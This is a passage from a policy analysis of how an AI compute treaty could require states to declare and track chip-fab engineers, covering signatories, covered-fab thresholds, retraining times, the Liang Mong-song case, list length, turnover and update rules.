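Fab managers do worse on scarcity, because a state could promote an experienced deputy to run a secret fab and leave the well-known plant head where she is. Managers are also less likely to report the fab, since a government can choose them for their loyalty. Even if each had the half-percent yearly chance of reporting used in the earlier example, five managers would add only about a 2.5% chance per year of at least one report.

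Managers would be more useful as signatories. The treaty could require each to sign the part of the declaration that she is in a position to know:

- Module managers would confirm who works in their teams and whether anyone has worked at another site.
- Production planners would confirm the numbers of wafers started, finished and scrapped.
- The plant head would confirm the declaration for the whole site.

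This resembles Scher's proposal for statements signed by at least five employees, but the treaty would choose the posts, so the state could not simply pick its five most trusted people. It would also replace a vague denial with specific claims. If a planner signs a statement that 10,000 wafers were started and 7,000 were finished or scrapped, the verifier can ask where the other 3,000 are. Inspectors could count those still in production.

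The House amendment would require the US government to send letters to the chief executives of tool makers, setting out their legal obligations and the penalties for violations. An executive who had received such a letter could hardly claim ignorance. The treaty's technical body could send similar letters to signatories before each declaration.

Signatures do not guarantee honesty, because a government that ordered a manager to lie would not punish her for it. Other states could deny her a visa, but this would hardly matter to her unless she travels, for example to visit foreign suppliers. Punishing someone who signed under threat would also be harsh. To encourage people to come forward, the treaty could spare those who correct a false statement before anyone discovers it.

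States should also promptly report any change of signatory and make the former signatory available for interview. If a lithography module manager left a week before the declaration was due, the verifier would want to know whether she had refused to sign.

The declaration should list plant heads and production planners as signatories, separately from the specialists. A lithography module manager will usually be on the specialist list already, because the patterning duty includes approving exposure settings.

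### Memory, packaging, masks, construction and supplies

Memory engineers should be on the name list if their fab can make high-bandwidth memory. The patterning, integration and yield duties describe their work well enough, so the annex only needs to list those fabs as covered. The American Enterprise Institute counts memory, logic-chip fabrication and packaging as the three main bottlenecks for China's AI chips, with logic the hardest to overcome.

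Other memory fabs matter because of their scanners. The Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough ASML machines for three years of expansion, according to IO+. A spare scanner is easier to divert than one in daily use because removing it doesn't interrupt production. Engineers at these fabs need not be named in the declarations unless they service the scanners.

Advanced-packaging engineers belong on a post list if they set the process that joins AI processors to their memory, while a headcount is enough for other packaging staff. A secret fab would have to recruit some of these engineers or send its chips to a declared packaging plant, whose engineers might notice processors from an unknown source. Article VI of the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues already covers packaging plants, so inspectors could compare the number of processors arriving there with the number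 that declared fabs shipped.

The patterning duty already covers the engineers at mask makers who correct and approve masks. Mask makers need only declare how many technicians write and inspect masks, because the company's order book would reveal more than their names would. If each of the roughly 100 exposures in a 7 nm process used its own mask, even a copied chip would require an order of about 100 masks. The treaty should require mask makers to report orders for covered fabs and for any customer they cannot match to a declared fab.

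Cleanroom builders should stay off the list. Many leave before the chipmaking equipment arrives, and their skills are also useful for building fabs that make older chips. They could still be valuable whistleblowers. Construction companies should report large cleanroom projects, including the address and the customer, without naming their workers.

The list should also leave out employees of gas and chemical suppliers. Chipmaking draws on hundreds of suppliers across dozens of countries, and most delivery staff would be easy to replace. Regular deliveries of specialised chemicals to an unexplained address are better evidence than the driver's name, so the treaty should track the shipments as part of its monitoring of key inputs.

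## People with the same skills in older fabs and other industries

An engineer who adjusts exposure settings in a fab that makes chips for cars does not have to appear in the declaration, because the annex applies only to people who work at or for a covered fab. A state could still hire her to work in a secret fab. The number of people in her position depends on where the treaty sets the boundary between covered fabs and legacy fabs, which it does not monitor because their processes are too old.

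### Where to draw the line

Existing texts classify 28 nm chips differently. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is an earlier version of the agreement by Scher and colleagues. It calls chips "advanced" if they are made with a 28 nm process or a more advanced one. The American rules on chip-factory subsidies count 28 nm logic as legacy, according to the June 2026 text in eCFR's *Legacy semiconductor*.

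American export controls are narrower. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) defines "advanced-node" logic as chips made at 16/14 nm or below, or with non-planar transistors, which stand up from the wafer's surface instead of lying flat. A 22 nm process with flat transistors is therefore neither legacy under the subsidy rules nor advanced under the export rules.

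Both sets of American rules have separate limits for memory. Flash memory with 128 or more layers is advanced under the export rules, and YMTC already produces 232 layers in volume, according to *Fab Tracker February 2026*. For DRAM, the type of memory in high-bandwidth memory, the export rules set three limits, and exceeding any one of them is enough:

- a memory cell smaller than 0.0026 square micrometres
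- a density above 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre
- more than 3,000 through-silicon vias, the vertical wires that connect stacked chips.

The table shows which production lines each definition would cover. The last column is a fourth option, which would cover any fab with an immersion or extreme-ultraviolet scanner.

| Production line | Tentative draft | Subsidy rules | Export rules | Scanner test |
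|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC's 28 nm logic | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Flat-transistor 22 nm logic | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| SMIC's 14 nm logic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SK Hynix's newest DRAM | Presumably | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| YMTC's 232-layer flash | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Power chips with features wider than 100 nm | No | No | No | No |

The limit on through-silicon vias suits a compute treaty well because AI processors need stacked memory, but the flash limit is a poor fit because it would require declarations for YMTC's process engineers, who work on the wrong kind of memory.

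The argument for a 28 nm line is that an old process can still make AI chips, though worse ones. Suppose, for illustration, that a 28 nm chip did a twentieth of the work of an H100. Matching the 1,600 H100s in the earlier example would take 32,000 chips. At 32 chips per wafer and a 45% yield, those chips would require about 2,200 wafers, or a little over two months' production at a secret fab that processes 1,000 wafers a month.

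Matching 100,000 H100s would take the same fab more than 11 years. A large legacy fab processing 40,000 wafers a month could do it in under four months, and the state would not have to hide the building. The state would then have to run two million chips, which would need far more space and electricity than 100,000 H100s and would be easier to find. A 28 nm cutoff is therefore mainly a safeguard against known fabs switching to AI chips.

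The tentative draft uses its 28 nm figure only as an outer limit. It defines AI chips as being at least that advanced, but many other chips are too, and the draft mainly restricts sales of those to countries outside the treaty. A drafter who copied the figure into the definition of a covered fab could therefore cover more fabs than the draft is meant to.

Process labels are also hard for an inspector to check, whereas scanners are easy to see. The Bureau of Industry and Security's equipment rules separate scanners partly by whether they can print features of 45 nm or less at the lowest possible k1, which is 0.25. Feature size is k1 times the wavelength of the light, divided by the numerical aperture, which cannot exceed 1 in air. A scanner with 193 nm light and no water under its lens therefore cannot get below 0.25 × 193 / 1, or about 48 nm, so the 45 nm threshold excludes every dry scanner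 that uses this light, but not immersion scanners.

A test based on immersion scanners would cover many fabs that have nothing to do with AI. Requiring all of them to file names would be excessive, so the treaty should require names only from fabs that are covered by the export rules' logic limits or can make high-bandwidth memory. Fabs that have immersion scanners but meet neither condition could form a middle group with lighter duties.

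Fabs can also change category. *Fab Tracker February 2026* reports that Micron plans to buy a fab in Taiwan from the foundry PSMC and convert it to DRAM, with production increasing from 2027, and that Samsung is moving capacity from flash to DRAM. If the treaty covered a fab only after it made its first qualifying chip, engineers could spend a year preparing the new process before anyone declared them. The treaty should instead cover a fab as soon as its owner starts installing equipment for the new process.

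The treaty also needs a rule for sites that mix old and new production. Bureau of Industry and Security guidance describes a warning sign that makes two buildings count as one facility unless the company obtains an advisory opinion resolving it. The treaty could likewise treat connected buildings as one covered fab until the state shows that wafers and engineers do not move between them.

### Which skills carry over

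There is little evidence on how long people take to retrain. The best figure is still the one to two years that companies gave for engineers new to the industry. Someone who has already worked in a cleanroom should need less time.

Engineers who make 28 nm logic are the closest match. They already use immersion scanners, correct masks and combine hundreds of steps. They lack practice in splitting one layer's pattern over several exposures and in making non-planar transistors, which requires etching thin upright fins and coating the sides evenly. An engineer from a 180 nm fab knows how to control a process and trace a defect, but she is used to much larger tolerances.

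According to the Hoover Institution, discrete, analogue and other such chips, including power chips, made up 33% of chip revenue in 2022, compared with 44% for logic and 23% for memory. Engineers who make power chips use furnaces, etchers and ion implanters similar to those used to make AI processors. Their knowledge of how chips behave at high voltage is of little use for AI processors, though, and many have never had to align layers to within a few nanometres.

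Image-sensor makers often build the light-sensitive layer and its circuits on separate wafers, then thin the wafers and bond them together. This work prepares their engineers well for stacking memory or joining it to a processor. Making micro-mechanical devices, such as the motion sensors in phones, requires etching deep holes with straight walls, which is similar to etching through-silicon vias. Engineers from either field might not know how to make a small transistor, so a state might want them more for packaging and memory than for its processor fab.

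Flat-panel display makers build thin-film transistors on sheets of glass. Like chipmakers, they deposit, print and etch in automated factories, but their lines are typically a few micrometres wide. A 2-micrometre line is 50 times as wide as the 40 nm lines an immersion scanner prints. Display engineers could help with film deposition or defect analysis much sooner than with patterning. Solar-cell engineers have less relevant experience, since most solar production needs little or no lithography. Their work with furnaces and thin films is useful, but they are used to factories that aim mainly to produce large areas cheaply, and success in a chip fab is measured very differently.

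Patterning and measurement engineers who make disk-drive heads have some of the skills that chipmaking needs. They work with magnetic films a few nanometres thick and features tens of nanometres wide. But a head has no dense network of transistors and wiring, and its magnetic metals would contaminate a chip line.

Precision-optics specialists align lenses and mirrors and measure tiny errors in their shape. With the tool maker's software, they could help repair or recalibrate a scanner, so they are relevant to the scanner-service duty. But they know little about running a manufacturing process.

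Researchers in university cleanrooms, such as doctoral students, may deposit, pattern, etch and measure a device themselves, so they understand how the steps affect each other. But they have usually made only a few samples and have never had to produce thousands of matching wafers.

The times below are rough estimates of how long an experienced person would need to become useful in a working AI-chip fab. Only the university figure comes from a survey, and it assumes that most engineers new to the industry come from universities.

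| Current work | Closest work in an AI-chip fab | Estimated retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 28 nm logic | All three process duties | 3–6 months |
| Older logic | Patterning, yield analysis | 6–12 months |
| Power and analogue chips | Deposition, etch, yield analysis | 6–12 months |
| Image sensors | Wafer bonding, packaging, yield analysis | 6–12 months |
| Micro-mechanical devices | Etching for stacked memory and packaging | 6–12 months |
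| Disk-drive heads | Patterning, deposition, measurement | 6–12 months |
| Flat-panel displays | Deposition, defect analysis | About a year, longer for patterning |
| Solar cells | Furnaces, deposition | 1–2 years |
| Precision optics | Scanner repair and calibration | About a year for one type of scanner |
| University cleanrooms | Junior work in any of the three duties | 1–2 years |

These times assume that experienced colleagues are available. In a secret fab, much would depend on whether a few experienced leaders could direct everyone else.

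### Liang Mong-song at Samsung and SMIC

The best-known test of this is the career of Liang Mong-song, a Taiwanese engineer who has worked for three of the world's main chipmakers. He spent 17 years at TSMC, according to Caixin's *Clash of Two Tech Whizzes Reflects Leading Chipmaker SMIC at Crossroads* (2020). He left in 2009, taught at universities in Taiwan and South Korea, and formally joined Samsung in July 2011. More than 20 other TSMC employees reportedly went to Samsung too.

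Samsung was then struggling to get from 28 nm to 20 nm. Liang argued for skipping 20 nm and going straight to 14 nm, and Samsung started mass production at 14 nm about half a year before TSMC reached the equivalent stage. TSMC commissioned an expert report that compared the two companies' chips under electron microscopes. SemiWiki quotes the report's conclusion that their 14 nm and 16 nm products could be hard to tell apart by structure alone. An executive at a chip-design company told CommonWealth Magazine that Samsung could not have caught up so fast unless someone had passed on know-how.

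TSMC sued Liang over leaked trade secrets, which included 28 nm process technology, according to Patterson's *TSMC Wins Lawsuit Against Ex-Employee Now at Samsung* (2015). A lower court ruled for Liang, but Taiwan's Supreme Court ruled for TSMC in 2015. According to the law firm TIPLO's *TSCM Wins Case Against Former Exec for Leaking Trade Secrets to Samsung* (2015), the Supreme Court barred him from working for Samsung until the end of that year and from disclosing information about TSMC's research staff, so that Samsung could not use it to recruit them.

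TSMC also argued that Liang could have saved Samsung a lot of time and money by advising it which direction to take, without revealing any secrets. Such advice is probably the most important thing an experienced leader brings to a weaker team. Someone who has watched five approaches fail can, without any documents, tell her new colleagues not to try them.

But Samsung already had its own fabs, thousands of engineers, and technology licensed from IBM. TSMC paid for the report on the similarities and had an interest in its result. The case shows that a small group can speed up a strong company's progress, but it doesn't show that such a group can build a strong company.

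SMIC's case is closer to what a secret fab would face, because its engineers were further behind. Liang became its co-chief executive in 2017. Wccftech's *SMIC & Chinese Pursuit of Latest 5nm Chip Process Will Be Gutted* reproduces a translation of his December 2020 resignation letter, in which he wrote that he had led more than 2,000 engineers through five generations of development, from 28 nm to 7 nm, in about three years. He thought an average company would need more than ten. He later withdrew his resignation.

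Liang may have overstated his achievements in his resignation letter. Digitimes also credits him with helping to speed up five generations, but it may be relying on his account. A team can finish developing a process before it can make chips with a good yield, and teams can work on several generations at once. Even so, SMIC's 7 nm processor in the Mate 60 Pro shows that the process worked. The 28 nm threshold would barely have covered SMIC in 2017, but six years later its engineers were making chips well within the range that the export rules restrict.

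SMIC also had other help. Its founder, Richard Chang, hired a team of TSMC engineers when he set it up in 2000, according to Verdict. TSMC later accused SMIC of copying its documents down to the typing errors, and a jury found for TSMC on 61 of 65 trade-secret claims, according to LexisNexis' *TSMC v. SMIC*. A list of personnel would not reveal this kind of copying. Most of SMIC's 7 nm work also depended on imported machines and materials, according to Caixin.

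Chiang Shang-yi, a former chief technology officer of TSMC, left SMIC to help set up Hongxin, a chip company in Wuhan. He resigned within a year as the company ran out of cash before production had begun, according to Caixin. We can learn little from this about a secret fab with government backing, because Hongxin failed before anyone could test whether its engineers were good enough.

These cases suggest that a state would want a few leaders who have already made advanced chips and a larger number of engineers from fabs one or two generations behind. A declaration that covered only the leaders would miss most of these people but include those the state would find hardest to replace.

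### Four rules for people outside covered fabs

A treaty could require states to list everyone with the relevant skills, wherever they work. Only this rule would cover a patterning engineer at a disk-drive company or a retired lithographer before they took a suspicious job. But it would also apply to thousands of employers that have no part in AI. They would have to judge which of their staff could learn to make advanced chips, and the job duties listed in the annex would not help, because those describe only people's current work.

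Such a long list would also make it easier to hide a covert crew. If the list had 20,000 names and 10% of those people changed jobs each year, a crew of 30 would account for 1.5% of the year's 2,000 moves, and nobody would have time to investigate the rest. A state could even leave someone out and claim it had judged her skills differently.

Listing only the staff of covered fabs would take much less work, because legacy fabs and other industries would file nothing and inspectors could check every name on site. Liang's career partly supports this rule, which would have covered him and the other TSMC engineers who worked on advanced processes.

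A state could evade the declarations by hiring as few listed people as possible. Suppose it staffed a secret fab with 5 listed engineers from covered fabs and 25 unlisted ones from 28 nm fabs. If the verifier had a 5% chance of noticing each departure, as assumed earlier, it would have a 23% chance of noticing at least one of the 5. If the list included all 30, that chance would rise to 79%. This assumes the verifier could watch a longer list equally well, which is doubtful.

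Having legacy fabs report their headcount, including how many people joined and left, would make up some of that difference without naming anyone. Small companies would struggle to match their jobs to the annex, so the rule should apply only to the middle group of fabs with immersion scanners. Makers of power chips or solar cells would have nothing to file.

A state could try to hide its recruitment from the returns by taking a few people from each fab. Suppose 15 legacy fabs each have 40 engineers in the listed duties, and 10% leave in a normal year. That makes about 4 leavers per fab and 60 in total. If the state takes 2 more from each, a typical fab reports 6 and the total rises to 90. If normal departures are random and independent, a fab would report 6 or more in about one normal year in five, so no single return would look odd. But chance alone would almost never produce a total of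 90.

The verifier should therefore add the returns together before looking at them one by one. But engineers' departures are correlated. If a hiring boom raised the normal rate from 10% to 15%, the total would also be 90, even with no secret fab. The verifier can use headcounts to decide when to ask questions, but rarely to answer them.

The fourth rule would require an entry whenever someone moved into or out of a covered role. The covered fab would report where each new hire had come from and, when an engineer left, her last duty and where she said she was going. If she left for a legacy fab, that fab would confirm her arrival, much as the Dutch and Chinese reports confirm a service visit. A power-chip company that never hired anyone from a covered fab would have no obligations under this rule.

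One export-control form already treats the movement of experienced people as a warning sign, although it covers companies instead of individual careers. Foundries use this Bureau of Industry and Security form to report on certain chip-design customers, and it includes a question about whether a customer's senior managers or technical leaders overlap with a company on a US screening list. Its examples of technical leaders include process engineers who lead teams.

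Liang's route to Samsung shows how this rule could fail. An entry from February 2009 would have correctly recorded that he was leaving TSMC for a university. He formally joined Samsung 29 months later, after teaching at its internal training institute. If the treaty recorded only the first destination, or stopped following people after two years, the verifier would have believed he was still a professor. States should therefore update the entry whenever a person changes jobs during the look-back period, and teaching a chipmaker's staff should count as a reportable job.

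The burden falls mostly on people who change jobs. An engineer who left a covered fab to open a restaurant would still have to tell the state, and some employers might avoid hiring people like her because of the paperwork. The rule also would not catch someone who goes straight from a legacy fab to a secret one. Legally, she has entered a covered role, but the only employer that could report it is the secret fab.

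The last three rules work better together than separately. Covered fabs would file names and movement entries, and legacy fabs with immersion scanners would file headcounts with joiners and leavers. A state that took its leaders from covered fabs would have to falsify their movement entries, and if it took the rest of its crew from 28 nm fabs, it would have to explain the leavers or falsify the headcount returns too. A display engineer would appear in a declaration only if she took a job at a covered fab.

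## How long the list would be and how fast it would go out of date

The annex's duties and the choice of fabs determine how many people a state would have to name. The closest published figures are the two from Scher and colleagues mentioned earlier, about a million people at AI hardware companies and perhaps a few thousand crucial researchers, but neither is a good guide to the length of a name list.

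### The published range

Scher and colleagues reach the high figure by adding up the staff of ten companies.

| Company | Employees | Year given |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 263,000 | 2024 |
| Huawei | 208,000 | 2024 |
| Intel | 125,000 | 2023 |
| TSMC | 84,000 | 2025 |
| SK Hynix | 47,000 | 2024 |
| ASML | 44,000 | 2024 |
| Micron | 43,000 | 2023 |
| Nvidia | 36,000 | 2025 |
| AMD | 26,000 | 2023 |
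| SMIC | 20,000 | 2023 |
| Total | 896,000 | |

Samsung and Huawei account for 53% of the total, although both have large businesses outside chipmaking, such as phones. Nvidia and AMD, which have no fabs, add 62,000. Without these four companies, the total falls to 363,000, which still includes accountants, sales staff and engineers who make older chips. TSMC used 305 manufacturing technologies in 2025, according to its annual report, and most of its customers' products are unrelated to AI.

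The figures come from different years too. The TSMC figure matches the company's headcount of 83,825 at the end of 2024, but a year later it employed 90,557 people, 8% more. The sum also leaves out some relevant employers, including the memory maker CXMT and every tool maker except ASML, so it isn't a reliable total for the industry either.

The low figure, a "few thousand" for chips, has no source or calculation behind it. The same paper does explain its estimate of about 5,000 AI researchers. It counts 2,708 contributors whom six companies named in their model announcements and technical papers, then allows for companies that publish less. The phrase "crucial researchers" also suggests people who invent new chip processes, but a secret fab could copy an existing one.

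### What company reports and official statistics leave out

TSMC divides its staff into 44,690 professionals, 24,917 technicians, 11,368 assistant engineers and clerical staff, and 9,582 managers. Most lithography, integration and yield engineers are presumably among the professionals, but so are many people the treaty would not cover. The company does not publish a count for any of the declarable roles.

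Official occupation codes don't separate these roles either. The American system has a code for semiconductor processing technicians but none for lithography, integration or yield engineers. An employer might classify them as industrial, chemical, materials or electronics engineers, categories that also include people who design packaging machines or refine oil. Government statistics can therefore help estimate how many technicians work in chip factories, but they can't show how many people perform the duties listed in the annex.

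Even the number of fabs depends on what counts as one. TSMC operates four sites that it calls Gigafabs, with a combined capacity of more than 13 million wafers a year. That is an average of about 270,000 wafers a month per site, nearly seven times the capacity of the large legacy fab in the earlier example. Counting each site as one fab would leave most of its engineers out of the estimate.

The estimate below therefore uses a standard fab that processes 40,000 wafers a month. The four Gigafabs together equal about 27 of these. Not all of that capacity would be covered, because the sites' processes range from 3 nm back to 130 nm.

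### A low, middle and high estimate

Dividing all of TSMC's professionals among those 27 standard fabs gives about 1,650 each. That figure is too high because many of those professionals work in research, at head office or at other plants. The estimate assumes 400 to 1,000 engineers per standard fab.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered standard fabs worldwide | 30 | 50 | 80 |
| Engineers per standard fab | 400 | 700 | 1,000 |
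| Share in patterning | 6% | 10% | 15% |
| Share in process integration | 5% | 8% | 12% |
| Share in yield and defect analysis | 4% | 7% | 13% |
| **Names at covered fabs** | 1,800 | 8,750 | 32,000 |
| Mask engineers outside the fabs | 200 | 750 | 2,000 |
| Scanner-service engineers | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| **Total names** | 4,000 | 13,500 | 42,000 |

All the inputs in the table are assumptions, and some are weaker than others:

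- The number of fabs depends mainly on memory. The low case includes advanced logic fabs and the memory lines that already make high-bandwidth memory. The high case adds almost every DRAM fab that could switch to it.
- The share in each role is the weakest input. Lithography is one of nine areas in TSMC's advertisement for process engineers, so an even split would put it at 11%. Patterning also includes some mask, etch and deposition work, but the total number of engineers includes people who only maintain equipment.
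- The high case allows for the ten-day rule for part-time work.
- The number of mask engineers is a guess, because mask makers vary in how much correction work they do themselves.

The middle case of 4,000 service engineers can be roughly checked against ASML's size and sales. ASML's *2025 Annual Report* gives a workforce of more than 44,000 full-time equivalents, so 4,000 would be about 9% of it. ASML sells about 130 immersion scanners a year. If it had done so for 15 years and all the machines were still running, there would be about 2,000 of them. That would mean two engineers per scanner, before counting extreme-ultraviolet machines, which seems plausible, but the real ratio could easily be half or twice as large.

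Even the high case is less than 5% of the 896,000 total. The low case is close to the "few thousand" that Scher and colleagues suggest, though it counts different people. Both extremes require every assumption to be wrong in the same direction. If only one assumption changes, whether the number of fabs, the engineers per fab or the combined share of engineers in the three roles, the total stays between about 10,000 and 19,000. Drafters should plan for a list of that size, then correct the estimate once states file their first headcount returns.

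These names would be spread across several countries. At the end of 2025, TSMC had 80,267 employees in Taiwan, including those of its subsidiary VisEra, according to TSMC's *2025 Sustainability Report*. That was 89% of its workforce. If TSMC ran 15 of the 50 standard fabs in the middle case, about 2,600 of its engineers, or 6% of its professionals, would be on the list. An employer of that size could compile its part of the list from its own records without much trouble.

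The totals leave out the plant heads and production planners who sign the declarations, perhaps a few hundred people. They also leave out everyone whom a state would report only in a post list or headcount.

### Former holders and the look-back period

Former holders of declarable roles make the list longer. Suppose there are N posts, a fraction r of their holders leave each year, and the look-back period is L years. The list then contains the N current holders and about r × N people from each of the past L years:

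names on the list = N × (1 + r × L)

With 10,000 posts, 5% leaving each year and a ten-year look-back, it would contain 15,000 names.

TSMC's turnover rates show how realistic 5% is. The Asia Business Daily's *TSMC's Employee Turnover Rate Soared to 17.6% in 2021* gives the rates for 2021 to 2023, and TSMC's sustainability report gives them for 2024 and 2025.

| Year | All staff who left | New employees who left |
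|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 6.8% | 17.6% |
| 2022 | 6.7% | 15.0% |
| 2023 | 3.7% | 8.9% |
| 2024 | 3.5% | |
| 2025 | 2.9% | 5.7% |

The average for all staff is 4.7%, so the illustrative 5% is reasonable over several years, though too high for 2025. TSMC's headcounts are consistent with the latest figure. The company hired just over 9,200 people in 2025 and its workforce grew by 6,732, which implies that about 2,500 people left, or 2.8% of the average workforce. A verifier could run the same check on any state that reported hires, departures and total headcount.

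The next table applies different rates to the middle case of 13,500 posts. The 10% rate is hypothetical and allows for companies that find it harder to keep their staff.

| Share leaving each year | Five-year look-back | Ten-year look-back |
|---|---|---|
| 2.9% (TSMC in 2025) | 15,500 | 17,400 |
| 4.7% (TSMC's five-year average) | 16,700 | 19,800 |
| 6.8% (TSMC in 2021) | 18,100 | 22,700 |
| 10% | 20,300 | 27,000 |

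TSMC's turnover may be a poor guide to turnover at other companies. According to the Asia Business Daily, which cites unnamed industry sources, TSMC responded to the staff departures of 2021 by asking its main partners not to hire its employees. Industry insiders told the newspaper that ASML still tries to avoid hiring TSMC's engineers. The newspaper attributes the later fall in turnover to higher bonuses and dividends, which a struggling competitor might not be able to afford. TSMC's rates also cover the whole company, and experienced engineers may leave more or less often than operators.

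The formula assumes the number of posts stays constant. In a growing industry, earlier departures came from a smaller workforce, so the list would contain fewer former holders than the formula gives. TSMC's professional staff grew by about 10% in 2025. If the number of declarable posts grew that fast for a decade, a ten-year look-back would cover only about six and a half times the current year's departures. At a turnover of 2.9%, the middle case would have about 2,500 former holders instead of 3,900.

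The treaty could shorten the list further by requiring states to report former holders only if they performed a listed duty for at least a year in total. In 2025, 5.7% of TSMC's first-year employees left. If that rate applies to the 9,200 people it hired, roughly 500 of them left, or a fifth of all departures. Many would not have finished their training. The one-year minimum should not apply to anyone who arrived with experience from another covered fab.

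A longer look-back adds relatively few names when turnover is low. At TSMC's 2025 turnover rate, extending it from five years to ten would add about 2,000 names worldwide. The length of the list is therefore a weak reason to choose a short period, though the people on it might object to reporting their jobs for a decade.

### Leaving the company and changing jobs inside it

Employees change jobs within TSMC much more often than they leave it. TSMC recorded 33,483 internal transfers in 2025, about 13 for every person who left. It reports transfer and rotation rates of 34.3% for professionals and 38.7% for managers, and it filled 64.3% of its vacancies internally.

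Under the definition proposed earlier, an engineer who moves from lithography to wafer cleaning is still declarable until her look-back period ends. The departure rate in the formula should therefore include everyone who gives up a listed duty, including those who stay with the company. TSMC does not report how many transfers involve giving up a listed duty. Some transferred employees probably do the same work at another fab, while others become managers or change speciality.

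If a quarter of the transfers took professionals out of listed duties, the departure rate would be about 11.5%, including the 2.9% who leave the company. The middle case would then produce a list of 29,000 names over ten years instead of 17,400. If every transfer took a professional out of listed duties, the list would have almost 64,000 names.

The last figure is much too high because the formula counts departures, not people. An engineer who leaves lithography in 2028, returns in 2030 and leaves again in 2032 counts as two departures but appears on the list only once. The more often a company rotates people through the same jobs, the more the formula overestimates the list's length.

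People who leave a listed role but stay with the company should remain on the list. Otherwise, a state could move a lithography engineer to the cleaning department on paper, wait for her name to drop off and then lend her to a secret fab. The employer still knows where these people are and need only confirm their current duty and site.

The number of transfers also affects what the verifier can notice. In a state with 2,000 listed engineers and 2.9% turnover, about 58 would leave their companies in a year, so another 30 leaving for a secret fab would stand out. At TSMC's 2021 rate, about 136 would leave even without a secret fab, so the verifier would need to know whether the whole industry was having an unusual year before treating a rise as suspicious. Almost 700 of the engineers would also change jobs internally, and 30 false transfers among them would be very hard to spot from the totals.

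### How often states should update the list

At TSMC's 2025 rates, about 37% of the professionals on the list would leave their company or change jobs within it each year, or about 5,000 of the 13,500 current holders. The table compares three update rules, assuming that changes occur at random through the year and that each one makes an entry inaccurate.

| Update rule | Entries to correct | Average share of entries out of date | Longest delay |
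|---|---|---|---|
| Once a year | 4,200 per filing | 17% | 12 months |
| Every quarter | 1,200 per filing | 5% | 3 months |
| Within 14 days of each change | 14 per day | About 1% | 14 days |

A yearly filing needs fewer corrections because it combines several changes by the same person into one, but this can hide moves from a verifier. If a state lent an engineer to a secret fab in February and brought her back in November, the January lists before and after could both be accurate and place her at Fab 2. A small secret fab could make all 1,600 chips in the earlier example between two filings.

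If the treaty copied the mid-April deadline for biological weapons reports, the delay would be longer and, on average, about a quarter of the entries would be out of date.

Reporting every change within two weeks would keep the list accurate, but it would produce many reports of harmless changes. A reorganisation could trigger thousands at once. Evertiq's *ASML plans 1,700 job cuts despite record 2025 result and strong outlook* (2026) describes a plan to assign most of ASML's engineers to specific products and modules and to remove some leadership roles. The plan would cut a net total of about 1,700 positions, or nearly 4% of the workforce.

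Most of the engineers in such a reorganisation would keep doing similar work. If the treaty required a report whenever someone's department or title changed, the verifier would have to search through all the reports for the few changes that mattered. Defining entries by duty and site would avoid most of these reports. For example, an ASML engineer who calibrates scanners at the same site before and after a reorganisation would need no new report.

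Different changes could have different deadlines. When someone leaves a company, moves abroad or starts work at a site that no state has declared, the state should report it within 14 days. At TSMC's 2025 turnover rate, company departures would produce about 390 reports a year worldwide, or seven or eight a week. At its 2021 rate, they would produce about 18 a week, which a small office could still handle. States could report changes of duty and moves between declared fabs every quarter, with the start and end dates of each. This would match the 90-day chip register updates in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues.

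The quarterly filing should include short assignments that ended before the filing date. Otherwise it would omit assignments that began and ended between filings, as a yearly filing would, though it would omit fewer of them.

Visits by service engineers need a separate log because they are so frequent. If 2,000 scanners each had two maintenance visits a year, with two engineers on each visit, there would be 8,000 engineer visits a year. If both the host state and the employer's state reported each one, there would be 16,000 entries, three times the number of staff changes. Companies could export these entries from their travel and access records each month. The name list would need to change only when an engineer started or stopped servicing scanners.

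### Whether AI would shrink the list

Fabs already use AI for some of the work in the annex. TSMC uses machine learning and computer vision to analyze yield, control processes and find defects on wafers, and it has begun using generative AI to detect process variations sooner. It also uses AI to assign wafers to machines. ASML reports that AI can make preventive maintenance more efficient.

These tools have not reduced TSMC's total staff so far. The company's workforce changed as follows in 2025:

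| Category | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers | 8,737 | 9,582 | +10% |
| Professionals | 40,477 | 44,690 | +10% |
| Assistant engineers and clerical staff | 10,207 | 11,368 | +11% |
| Technicians | 24,404 | 24,917 | +2% |

TSMC's professional staff, the group most likely to include declarable engineers, grew about five times as fast as its technician staff. Revenue rose by 32%, so the company earned more per employee, but higher prices and a different mix of chips could explain much of that. AI may have let TSMC expand with fewer new engineers than it would otherwise have needed, but how many fewer can't be estimated from these figures.

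In June 2026, TSMC's chairman, C. C. Wei, said he worried that Taiwan's low birth rate would leave too few engineers and technicians in future, according to Focus Taiwan. ASML expects its customer support business to keep growing even as it cuts other positions, Evertiq reports. Drafters should assume that the list will grow with the industry during a treaty's first years.

If AI reduced the number of engineers a fab needs, the list would not shrink immediately. Suppose automation halved the 8,750 posts at covered fabs over five years. With a ten-year look-back, the 4,375 people who lost their posts would each stay on the list as former holders for a decade after leaving. Meanwhile, thousands of experienced engineers would be looking for work, and a state that wanted to staff a secret fab would have more people to choose from.

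Automation would probably reduce the secret fab's crew too. If the verifier has a 5% chance of noticing each departure, as assumed earlier, halving the crew from 30 to 15 would cut its chance of noticing at least one from 79% to 54%. The list would become less useful for detecting a transfer even if every entry were correct.

Software can also replace some of the experience that makes these people scarce. TSMC says that its simplified programming tools let staff quickly turn years of manufacturing experience into standard procedures. A state that copied such a system from a declared fab might be able to run the process with less experienced people. They would still need help with faults that were new to the system, but they might get it remotely. TSMC already uses smart wearable devices for collaboration between remote teams. With similar equipment, an integration engineer could advise a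 secret fab from her desk at a declared one, and her name, duty and site on the list would all still be correct.

The technical body should track how many engineers declared fabs employ for every 1,000 wafers they process. If that ratio fell sharply, the body should lower its estimate of the smallest crew that could run a secret fab. The declarations would already contain the engineer and wafer counts.

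## Checking the declaration and protecting the people on it

An up-to-date list can still be false. Inspectors can stop someone at work in a fab and look for her name on the list, which exposes missing names. They can also pick a name from the list and look for that person in the fab, which exposes engineers who are working somewhere else. The second check matters more if a state lends staff to a secret fab, because their names stay on the list.

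### Records to compare with the list

Fabs, tool makers and patent offices already keep records that a verifier could compare with the declaration. A state can fake any one of these records, but it would struggle to keep all the fakes consistent.

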